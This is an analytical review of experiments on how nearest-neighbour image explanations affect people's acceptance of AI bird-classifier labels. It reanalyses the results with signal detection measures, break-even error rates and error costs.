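Participants named the species in a photograph, saw the AI's label with its explanation, and then named the species again. Each person did this for 12 birds from CUB-200, and the AI was wrong about half of them.

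### Images that don't fit the label

Morrison and colleagues showed the three training photographs nearest to the query image by cosine distance, whatever their species. The photographs had no species labels. They call an explanation correct if all three photographs show the species that the AI named, and incorrect if at least two show other species. "Matching" and "mismatched" are clearer names, because a "correct" explanation of a wrong label shows three birds of the wrong species.

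Each person saw three birds of each of these kinds:

| AI's label | Images | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Matching | A Magnolia Warbler, with three Magnolia Warblers |
| Right | Mismatched | A Nashville Warbler, with a Painted Bunting, a Yellow-breasted Chat and an American Redstart |
| Wrong | Matching | A Tennessee Warbler labelled Orange-crowned Warbler, with three Orange-crowned Warblers (invented) |
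| Wrong | Mismatched | A Tennessee Warbler labelled Orange-crowned Warbler, with three Tennessee Warblers |

The usual display, which shows examples from the predicted class, can produce only the first and third kinds. The fourth kind can work like a display of examples from a rival class, since the images may show the true species.

The three mismatched images showed a mixture of species in 90% of cases when the AI's label was right, but in only 40% when it was wrong. In the other 60% of wrong-label cases, all three showed a single species other than the one the AI had named.

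### Right labels with the wrong birds

The table shows how often people in the image group named the species correctly. The experts' approximate figures come from slides for a talk by Morrison and colleagues.

| | Before seeing the AI's label | With matching images | With mismatched images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 8.3% | 49.3% | 36.7% |
| Experts | 45.8% | about 57% | about 54% |

Someone who always copied the AI would score 50%. Non-experts scored very close to this when the example images matched the label, but 13 points lower when they didn't.

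These averages combine right and wrong labels, but the effect on right labels alone can be estimated. The 25 non-experts gave 150 answers with each kind of image, and in each case the AI's label was right for 75 of them. Their final answers were right 74 times with matching images and 55 times with mismatched ones. According to the paper's regression, only one or two of these right answers came when the AI was wrong. The same calculation for experts is less exact because it uses rounded figures.

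| Right labels that people gave as their final answer (estimates) | Matching images | Mismatched images |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 97% | 71% |
| Experts | nearly 100% | about 67% |

Mismatched images therefore seem to have made both groups lose between a quarter and a third of the AI's right answers. The estimate for experts could be slightly too high, because it assumes they never worked out the right species from the images when the AI's label was wrong.

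Morrison and colleagues conclude that mismatched images affected non-experts more than experts. They measured how often people changed a wrong first answer to the AI's right one. With mismatched images, this rate fell by 0.26 for non-experts (p = 0.01) and by 0.16 for experts (p = 0.10), though the regression implies almost no fall for experts.

This measure is a poor way to compare the groups because the slides define it as a share of all the times the AI was right. Experts who already know the bird have nothing to correct, but these cases still count and lower the rate. The estimates above suggest that experts had already named about 70% of the correctly labelled birds that came with matching images, but only about a third of those with mismatched images. They therefore had fewer mistakes to correct with matching images, which can hide the effect of the images. When their first answer was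 wrong, experts seem to have adopted the AI's correct label almost every time with matching images and about half the time with mismatched ones.

The gap in first answers also means that the two sets of photographs were not equally difficult. A photograph whose nearest neighbours come from several species may show a bird in an unusual pose or poor light, and people might hesitate over it whichever examples they saw. The researchers used only about ten photographs for each kind of trial, so a few difficult ones could affect the results considerably.

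### Experts who gave up a right answer

When the AI was wrong, experts were more likely to abandon a right answer if the images matched the AI's label. They kept their right answer at an average rate of 0.29 with matching images and 0.57 with mismatched images (p < 0.001). Non-experts had few right answers to keep.

Three photographs of the same wrong species can therefore persuade even people who know birds. Morrison and colleagues suggest that experts were convinced by how consistent the images were. Images that didn't match the AI's label may have helped because an expert who had answered "Tennessee Warbler" and then saw three Tennessee Warblers would have good reason to ignore the label.

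The size of this difference is uncertain because the photographs differed between the two conditions, and experts could keep a right answer only if they had already given one. If they recognised more of the birds shown with mismatched images, the rate would be higher even if the images had no effect.

Experts named 55% of the birds correctly with the AI's help and 46% on their own, while the AI alone named 50% correctly. The AI would be much harder to beat in ordinary use, since it correctly identified the birds in 86% of all 1,864 test photographs from the bird families in the study.

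### Is it a mistake to doubt mismatched images?

Morrison and colleagues say that mismatched images "deceive" people into rejecting correct labels. In this experiment, a mismatch did not indicate whether the label was correct, because the researchers chose equal numbers of matching and mismatched explanations for correct and incorrect labels. In ordinary use, a mismatch could be a useful warning, since a classifier is probably more likely to be wrong about a photograph whose nearest neighbours belong to other species.

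For instance, suppose that the images are mismatched for 10% of right labels and 50% of wrong ones. These rates are invented, but the totals are those of the 1,864 photographs:

| | Right labels | Wrong labels | Share of labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching images | 1,448 | 127 | 92% |
| Mismatched images | 161 | 128 | 56% |

It would then make sense to check a label more carefully when the images don't fit it. Showing only examples from the predicted class avoids the confusion of seeing a Nashville Warbler with a Painted Bunting, but it also removes this warning. Naming the species under each image might help people use the warning, because they would know the images showed another species and could check whether it was a better match.

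Some participants asked for something similar. The researchers asked when an explanation should use confident words such as "definitely" and when cautious ones such as "might be". One person wanted confident wording only when the reference pictures all matched and no other species looked similar. The wording had no measurable effect on how people used the AI's advice.

### Text explanations and a second analysis

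The other half of the participants read descriptions such as "a yellow belly black stripes on its breast and a grey head". An incorrect description contained at least one false detail, such as a grey head on a Cerulean Warbler. When descriptions were incorrect, the rate at which non-experts changed a wrong answer to the AI's right one fell by only 0.03 (p = 0.68).

The results don't show that text is safer than images. Morrison and colleagues advise against comparing the two directly, because a false detail in a sentence is a different kind of error from a photograph of another bird. Many of the descriptions were also so general that they could fit several species, so people may have paid little attention to them.

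*Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) appears to report the same data, with the same 136 participants in groups of the same sizes, so it does not independently confirm the earlier results. It adds a questionnaire about whether people prefer to think in words or pictures. People who preferred words lost the most accuracy when the example images were mismatched.

This finding is tentative. Spitzer and colleagues tested 18 hypotheses and treated p-values below 0.1 as significant, so one or two apparent effects could easily arise by chance. Dividing 67 people by both bird knowledge and thinking style also leaves very small groups.

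### Predicting what a classifier will say

People's beliefs about the classifier may matter as well as their knowledge of birds. *Won't You See My Neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022) tested whether similar images help people form a mental model of a classifier, an idea of how it works that they can use to predict what it will do.

Some of the images were related to baseball, and most of the others showed different sports. The 149 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, needed no specialist knowledge. For each image, they said whether they thought it was about baseball, predicted whether the classifier would label it as baseball, and rated their confidence. They then saw the classifier's label.

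Each person judged three blocks of 20 images. In the second and third blocks, one group also saw the four nearest images from either class. To find these, the researchers reduced each image's 4,096 features to two coordinates and measured the distance between the resulting points. They deliberately chose many images whose neighbours came from the other class.

The classifier was right about 14 images in each block. If someone judged every image correctly and assumed that the classifier would too, 14 of their predictions in each block would be correct.

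| Average correct predictions out of 20 | No neighbours | Neighbours in blocks 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| Block 2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Block 3 | 12.8 | 14.3 |

The neighbours helped. In the last block, the group that saw them scored 1.5 images higher than the group that didn't (p < 0.0001), and was slightly less confident despite being more accurate. But even this group did barely better than it would have by assuming that the classifier was always right.

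People predicted the classifier's label more accurately when more of the neighbours belonged to the class it assigned. They may simply have counted the neighbours, since four pictures of baseball are a fair sign that the label will be "baseball". Counting is less useful in an accept-or-reject task, where the screen already shows the AI's label.

### Neighbours that change how people see the image

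The neighbours also made people worse at judging the images themselves. The group that would later see neighbours answered the baseball question correctly for 98.9% of images in the first block. With neighbours on the screen, this fell to 92.4% in the second block and 93.4% in the third, while the other group stayed at about 98%. According to the abstract of *Won’t you see my neighbor?*, accuracy suffered most when the neighbours included images from the wrong class.

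Glasgow and colleagues suggest that people began to see the images in line with the classifier's predictions. People may instead have confused the two questions and answered the first with what they expected the classifier to predict. Either way, they made more mistakes about something they could recognise almost perfectly without help. The effect might be smaller in ordinary use, where fewer images would have neighbours from the wrong class.

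### How people thought the classifier worked

Participants wrote about 8,000 comments explaining their predictions. Those shown no neighbours tended to discuss details of the image, while those shown neighbours wrote more about the classifier and looked for patterns across images.

Some people assumed the classifier reasoned as they did. One wrote that a soccer ball was much larger than any ball in a typical baseball image, although nothing in the experiment showed the classifier compared ball sizes. Another, who predicted well, had expected bats and gloves to matter but came to think the field and uniforms mattered more. People who predicted poorly often found no pattern, and one said only their confusion had changed during the experiment.

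These comments show what people believed, but the researchers did not test whether the classifier relied on fields and uniforms. Participants also learned the classifier's answer after every image, so they could revise their ideas as they went. Morrison's participants received no such feedback and had to decide whether three unfamiliar birds were a reason to doubt the label.

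## What the experiments show when their numbers are compared

When a display led people to reject more of the AI's wrong labels, they usually rejected more of its right labels too. The table gives both rates for the studies that published them, but for the 2021 experiments it covers only the unaltered photographs.

| Images and study | Display | Wrong labels rejected | Right labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
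| Dogs, 2021 | Confidence only | 41.7% | 75.1% |
| Dogs, 2021 | Nearest neighbours | 33.0% | 79.6% |
| Everyday objects, 2021 | Confidence only | 60.8% | 85.6% |
| Everyday objects, 2021 | Nearest neighbours | 63.3% | 89.3% |
| Birds, 2022 | No neighbours | 41.2% | 89.8% |
| Birds, 2022 | Whole-image neighbours | 33.2% | 96.3% |
| Birds, 2022 | EMD-Corr, boxes hidden | 35.4% | 92.9% |
| Birds, 2022 | EMD-Corr, boxes shown | 50.3% | 84.9% |
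| Birds, 2022 | CHM-Corr, boxes hidden | 38.8% | 92.7% |
| Birds, 2022 | CHM-Corr, boxes shown | 53.5% | 86.0% |
| Birds, PCNN study | Predicted-class examples | 22.3% | 91.0% |
| Birds, PCNN study | Rival-class examples | 49.3% | 79.8% |
| Birds, HIVE | ProtoPNet patches | 46.4% | 73.2% |
| Birds, HIVE | ProtoTree patches | 37.2% | 66.0% |
| Birds, InfoDisent | Prototype patches | 42.7% | 80.7% |
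| Birds, EPIC | Prototype patches | 29.4% | 61.1% |

The main exception is the 2021 experiment on everyday objects, where the neighbours improved both rates. The remaining studies measured something else. The 2024 study of editable patches reports only overall accuracy, the study of highlighted regions collected ratings, and Morrison and colleagues asked people to name the species.

### Sensitivity and response bias

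The d′ values given for the dog experiment come from signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology that separates good judgement from a general readiness to say yes. The theory assumes that each label gives a person evidence that it is right, and that the person accepts the label if the evidence exceeds a cut-off. Right labels produce more evidence on average, but the evidence for right and wrong labels follows two overlapping bell-shaped normal curves.

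Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the centres of the two curves. Response bias, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them:

d′ = z(share of right labels accepted) − z(share of wrong labels accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of right labels accepted) + z(share of wrong labels accepted)]

Here z is the normal quantile, the point on a standard normal curve with the given share of the area to its left. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. People lean towards accepting labels when c is negative and towards rejecting them when it is positive.

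With CHM-Corr's boxes, people accepted 85.99% of right labels and 46.55% of wrong ones. The quantiles are 1.08 and −0.09, so

d′ = 1.08 − (−0.09) = 1.17

c = −½ × (1.08 − 0.09) = −0.50

The papers don't report d′ or c. The values below are calculated from their published rates.

| Bird display | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| No neighbours | 1.05 | −0.75 |
| Whole-image neighbours | 1.35 | −1.11 |
| EMD-Corr, boxes hidden | 1.09 | −0.92 |
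| EMD-Corr, boxes shown | 1.04 | −0.51 |
| CHM-Corr, boxes hidden | 1.17 | −0.87 |
| CHM-Corr, boxes shown | 1.17 | −0.50 |
| Predicted-class examples, PCNN study | 0.58 | −1.05 |
| Rival-class examples, PCNN study | 0.82 | −0.43 |

The patch boxes hardly changed d′ but moved c much closer to zero. They seem to have made people more doubtful without helping them tell right labels from wrong ones. Accuracy with CHM-Corr still rose from 65.7% to 69.7%, because half the labels in the test were wrong. On such a test, someone with a d′ of 1.17 does best with a c of 0, which gives 72% accuracy.

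The results were similar in the 2022 experiment on everyday objects, where d′ was 1.87 without EMD-Corr's boxes and 1.86 with them, and 1.97 without CHM-Corr's boxes and 1.86 with them. None of the four comparisons suggests that the boxes improved people's judgement.

Whole-image neighbours have the highest d′ of any bird display, although the people who saw them rejected fewer wrong labels than any other group in the 2022 experiment. Their d′ is high because these people accepted nearly every right label, and d′ rises steeply as that rate approaches 100%.

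### How far to trust these values

These values have no proper margins of error, because calculating them would require each person's answers. Treating every answer as independent gives a rough 95% interval of −0.2 to +0.2 for the effect of CHM-Corr's boxes on d′. The true interval is wider, because answers from the same person tend to resemble each other. A gain of 0.2 would add about 3 percentage points to the accuracy of an unbiased person on a balanced test set, so the boxes may still have helped a little.

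A rate near 100% makes d′ unstable. Participants shown whole-image neighbours rejected about 33 of roughly 885 correct labels. Rejecting nine more would have lowered their d′ from 1.35 to 1.24.

Pooling participants' responses can also distort d′. For example, two people could both have a d′ of 2, even though one is very trusting and the other very doubtful. The first accepts 98% of correct labels and 50% of wrong ones, and the second accepts 50% and 2%. Their average rates are 74% and 26%, which give a d′ of 1.28.

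Seeing rival-class examples seems to have made some people much more doubtful of the labels than others. Nguyen and colleagues report a standard deviation between people of 17 points for the correct rejection rate and 14 points for the correct acceptance rate. If the two rates varied independently, overall accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 11 points. The published figure is 8, which suggests that people who rejected more wrong labels also tended to reject more right ones. The pooled d′ of 0.82 may therefore be too low.

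The formula also assumes that the evidence varies equally for right and wrong labels. It may vary more for wrong labels, since some mistakes are obvious and others involve nearly identical species. If it varied 1.5 times as much, the distance between the two curves for CHM-Corr would be 1.02 without boxes and 1.21 with them, measured in standard deviations of the right labels. That would mean the boxes helped people judge the labels. If the evidence varied less for wrong labels, the boxes would have done harm. Researchers could find out which is true by asking people for their confidence in each answer as well as a yes or no.

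### What the confidence score could do alone

Every group in the 2022 experiment saw the classifier's confidence score. A rule that accepts a label whenever the score reaches some threshold shows how well people could have done using the score alone. The rule's rates follow from Nguyen and colleagues' tables of the classifiers' accuracy at different thresholds. Two of the thresholds below were chosen so that the rule accepts about as many correct labels as people did. For CHM-Corr, the threshold is the 45% that the researchers chose for their teams.

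| Bird labels | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network: people without neighbours | 89.8% | 41.2% | 1.05 |
| Plain network: accept at 75% confidence or more | 89.8% | 61.9% | 1.58 |
| Whole-image neighbours: people | 96.3% | 33.2% | 1.35 |
| Whole-image neighbours: accept at 45% or more | 96.1% | 38.1% | 1.46 |
| CHM-Corr: people with boxes | 86.0% | 53.5% | 1.17 |
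| CHM-Corr: accept at 45% or more | 93.7% | 46.0% | 1.43 |

In all three cases, the rule separated right labels from wrong ones better than people did. People who were not shown neighbours saw the same number the rule used, but caught a third fewer mistakes than the rule did.

Participants could not know how to interpret the confidence score, because nobody had told them how often a label with 75% confidence is right. Explaining clearly what the score means might therefore help people more than showing them similar photographs, but none of the bird experiments tested this.

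### How often the classifier is wrong

Changing the share of wrong labels can change which display is better. Suppose that one display makes people reject G points more of the wrong labels than another display, but accept L points fewer of the right ones. If both rates stay fixed, the first display gives more right decisions only when the share of wrong labels exceeds

break-even error rate = L / (L + G)

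When rival-class examples are compared with predicted-class examples, L is 90.99 − 79.78 = 11.21 points and G is 49.31 − 22.28 = 27.03 points. The break-even error rate is 11.21 / (11.21 + 27.03), or about 29%. Half the labels in the study were wrong, but the classifier gets only 11.4% of its labels wrong in ordinary use.

The next table applies the two groups' rates to classifiers of different accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues report the accuracy of the first four, and the last is hypothetical.

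| Classifier | Wrong labels | Accepting every label | Predicted-class examples | Rival-class examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ImageNet features | 37.0% | 63.0% | 65.6% | 68.5% |
| The same network with a comparator | 25.5% | 74.5% | 73.4% | 72.0% |
| ResNet-50 with wildlife features | 14.2% | 85.8% | 81.3% | 75.5% |
| The same network with a comparator (used in the study) | 11.4% | 88.6% | 83.2% | 76.3% |
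| A classifier that is right 95% of the time | 5.0% | 95.0% | 87.6% | 78.3% |

At the study classifier's real error rate, people would decide correctly about 76% of the time with rival-class examples and 83% with predicted-class examples. Someone who accepted every label would be right 88.6% of the time. More accurate classifiers make it even harder for people to do better than accepting every label.

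Given these rates, predicted-class examples are the best of the three options only when between 28.8% and 29.3% of labels are wrong. When fewer are wrong, it is better to accept every label without checking, and when more are wrong, it is better to show rival-class examples.

The other main comparisons reverse in the same way:

| Comparison | Better when more labels are wrong | Better when fewer are wrong | Break-even error rate | Error rate in ordinary use |
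|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs, 2021 | Confidence only | Nearest neighbours | 34% | 17.5% |
| Birds, 2022 | No neighbours | Whole-image neighbours | 45% | About 14% |
| Birds, 2022, CHM-Corr | Boxes shown | Boxes hidden | 31% | 16.7% |
| Birds, 2022, EMD-Corr | Boxes shown | Boxes hidden | 35% | 15.0% |
| Birds, PCNN study | Rival-class examples | Predicted-class examples | 29% | 11.4% |

In every row, the display that produces more correct decisions when half the labels are wrong produces fewer in ordinary use. The reweighted dog results already showed this for one experiment. If a paper reports only accuracy on a balanced test set, a designer who relies on it can therefore choose the display that works worse in ordinary use.

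### The value of an explanation

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes measuring an explanation by how much it improves decisions on a specific task. The baseline is the best score someone could get by always taking the same action, and in these experiments the natural choice is accepting every label. The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who makes full use of the available information. The difference between the two is the most that any explanation could add to the baseline score.

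A perfect judge could add 50 points to the 50% baseline on a balanced set of bird labels, but only 11.4 points to the 88.6% baseline in ordinary use with the classifier from the PCNN study. Guo and colleagues advise researchers to check this margin before they test an explanation on people, because no explanation can help much when the margin is small.

They also prove that an ideal decision-maker gains nothing from an explanation that a program computes from the image and the prediction, because such a person already knows how every feature of the image relates to the right answer. So if neighbours help, it must be by making up for what real people don't know or fail to notice. Most lay people don't know what a Caspian Tern looks like, so they could learn a lot from the photographs.

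Guo and colleagues illustrated the method on hospital records and chest X-rays by comparing two kinds of heatmap-like explanation with two examples: the nearest with the same predicted label and the nearest with a different one. These resemble predicted-class and rival-class examples. In theory, someone who saw only the explanation, and not the patient's data, could gain more from either example than from the heatmap-like explanations. But all four contained much less information than the patient's data, so a doctor would still have to examine the X-ray closely. The calculation assumes an ideal user, and the researchers warn that the ranking may not match how well the explanations work in practice.

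To measure how an explanation affects people, researchers need to compare people who see it with people who judge the same labels without it. The 2021 experiments made this comparison for nearest-neighbour examples, and the 2022 experiment made it for patch boxes. Both groups in the PCNN study saw examples, so that study lacks this comparison.

### When a missed mistake costs more

Accuracy treats a missed mistake and a needless rejection as equally bad. In many uses they aren't. If a missed mistake costs k times as much as a needless rejection, the more cautious of two displays is worth using when

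k > (right labels / wrong labels) × (L / G)

For rival-class examples with an error rate of 11.4%, this gives 7.76 × 0.415, or about 3.2. The table shows the total penalty per 1,000 labels, of which 114 are wrong and 886 are right. Each needless rejection adds 1.

| Cost of a missed mistake | Accept every label | Predicted-class examples | Rival-class examples | Reject every label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
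| 1 | **114** | 168 | 237 | 886 |
| 3 | **342** | 346 | 353 | 886 |
| 5 | 570 | 523 | **468** | 886 |
| 10 | 1,140 | 966 | **757** | 886 |
| 15 | 1,710 | 1,409 | 1,046 | **886** |

Rival-class examples are the best choice if a missed mistake is between about 3 and 12 times as bad as a needless rejection. Above about 12 times, it would be better to ignore the AI's labels and send every photograph to an expert. With a classifier that is wrong only 5% of the time, rival-class examples would not be worth using until a missed mistake was about 8 times as bad as a needless rejection.

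How heavily to weigh a needless rejection against a wrong label depends on what happens after the rejection. If an ornithologist rechecks the photograph in a few seconds, a needless rejection does little harm. If the photograph is discarded, the rejection could be as harmful as a wrong label. Guo and colleagues use the example of a doctor deciding on a biopsy, where an unnecessary procedure also harms the patient. Participants were not told in any of the experiments how much each kind of error mattered, so they had to decide for themselves how cautious to be.

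### Would people behave the same if errors were rare?

All these calculations assume that people accept and reject labels at the same rates however often the classifier is wrong. This is unlikely to be exactly true. Someone who learns that most labels are right has good reason to accept more of them, and on the equal-variance model the best cut-off is

best c = ln(k × wrong labels / right labels) / d′

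where ln is the natural logarithm. With equal costs, an error rate of 11.4% and the d′ of 0.82 measured with rival-class examples, the best c is −2.5. A person with that cut-off would accept 99.8% of right labels and 98% of wrong ones, and would be right 88.6% of the time, the same as someone who accepts everything. At this level of sensitivity, even the best possible cut-off brings almost no benefit.

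Even a smaller adjustment would make rival-class examples look better than they do in the table. If the people who saw them had been as willing to accept the classifier's answers as the people who saw predicted-class examples, they would have been right about 85% of the time in ordinary use, compared with 83% for the predicted-class group. The poor result with fixed rates therefore comes from people doubting the classifier too much, which training or a clear statement of its accuracy might reduce.

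People shown whole-image neighbours happened to use nearly the best cut-off for ordinary use. Their c was −1.11, and the best value, given their d′ and an error rate of 14.5%, is −1.31. This is why they do so well when their rates are reweighted, even though they caught only a third of the mistakes.

Rare errors could also lower sensitivity, because a person who has seen 50 correct labels in a row may stop comparing the photographs. Participants in these experiments had less reason to lose interest, since each judged about 30 labels and at least half were wrong. A better classifier would also make different mistakes, because it would get the easier photographs right.

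No experiment in the table varied the share of wrong labels, so it isn't clear which of these effects is largest. A direct test would show several groups the same display, with perhaps 10%, 25% and 50% of the labels wrong. It would need many answers, because the group with 10% wrong labels would have to judge 3,000 labels to produce 300 answers about wrong ones.

### Accurate decisions and appropriate reliance

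Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured how people rely on AI advice. They define appropriate reliance as telling right advice from wrong advice and acting on the difference. By this definition, someone who accepts every label from an accurate AI is only complying with it, even if doing so gives the most accurate decisions.

By this standard, rival-class examples did better than predicted-class ones. People shown rival-class examples rejected wrong labels 29 points more often than right ones, compared with 13 points for people shown predicted-class examples. By the standard of Guo and colleagues, both displays did worse than the baseline in ordinary use, and rival-class examples did worst. Which standard is appropriate depends on why a person is checking the labels. The number of right decisions matters most when the aim is to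 label a large collection of bird photographs accurately, but the ability to tell right labels from wrong ones matters more when the person is there to catch failures, for instance because the classifier may be shown birds it was never trained on.

Raees and Papangelis found no agreed way of measuring appropriate reliance. Changes to the system, such as adding explanations, improved appropriate reliance in seven of the studies, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six. The mixed results for similar photographs are therefore not unusual.

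Most of the reviewed studies asked people for their own answer first and then let them change it after seeing the AI's advice, so researchers could see when the AI changed someone's mind. In accept-or-reject tasks, which skip the first answer, researchers can't tell whether a person recognised the bird or simply believed the label. Little information is lost with lay people, since non-experts in the study by Morrison and colleagues named only 8% of the birds without help.

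### Differences between groups besides the display

One group in the 2022 experiment and one in the PCNN study saw almost the same display, about five neighbours of the predicted species, but d′ was 1.35 in the first group and 0.58 in the second. This difference is more than twice the largest difference between displays within either study. The participants, photographs and classifier can therefore matter more than the display, so a ranking of displays across studies means little.

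Several differences could have contributed:

- **The labels.** Each classifier in 2022 had its own photographs and mistakes, and the comparator in the PCNN study had already corrected many of the network's mistakes.
- **The confidence score.** The classifiers calculated their scores in different ways, so a score of 80% meant different things to different groups.
- **Sample photographs.** Everyone in the 2022 experiment also saw six typical photographs of the predicted species, but the sample screens from the PCNN study show none.
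- **Screening.** Only the 2022 experiment screened its participants.

In the 2022 experiment, even the group without neighbours saw the sample photographs, so the results don't show how people would do with only a species name, which is what many apps display. Neighbours might look more useful if the other group saw only a name, since someone who has never seen a Caspian Tern would then have nothing to compare the bird with.

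### AI models as stand-ins for participants

Testing several displays at several error rates would take thousands of answers, which AI models could supply cheaply. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tested whether models that read text and images respond to explanations as people do. They gave 14 models adapted versions of five human studies and compared how the models and the people ranked the explanations, because earlier research suggested that models reproduce rankings better than exact scores.

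A model can score too high or too low and still rank two explanations correctly if its errors on both are similar. Kenny and colleagues show that the ranking is guaranteed to be correct if the two errors differ by less than the gap between the human scores. In the 2022 bird experiment, people scored 65.50% without neighbours and 64.75% with whole-image neighbours, so a model's errors on the two displays would have to differ by less than 0.75 points to guarantee the right order.

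The results were less certain where human scores were close together. In one of the five studies, healthcare professionals had used different explanations to improve a classifier. The rankings of 12 of the 14 models agreed with the human ranking to some degree, but the agreement was clearly better than chance for only five.

For bird displays, testing whether models reproduce the acceptance rates for correct and wrong labels would be more useful than testing whether they reproduce overall accuracy. The gaps between displays are larger in these rates than in accuracy. In the PCNN study, for example, the correct rejection rates differ by 27 points. The rates can also be reweighted for any share of wrong labels, whereas a ranking by accuracy holds only for the share in the test.

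The models' prior knowledge would be a problem, though. One of the five studies taught people to estimate blood alcohol levels, and Kenny and colleagues replaced its data with invented features because the formula was probably in the models' training data. That data probably also included many named photographs of terns, so a model may recognise an Elegant Tern that a lay person would not. Hiding the species names would not remove that knowledge. Researchers might have to use computer-generated birds of invented species and check the model's answers against those of real people.

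Kenny and colleagues point out that repeated answers from one model also don't reproduce the differences between people. Rival-class examples seem to have made some people much more doubtful than others, and a model could match the average without showing this variation. The researchers recommend tests on models to complement studies with people, for example to decide which displays are worth testing on people.
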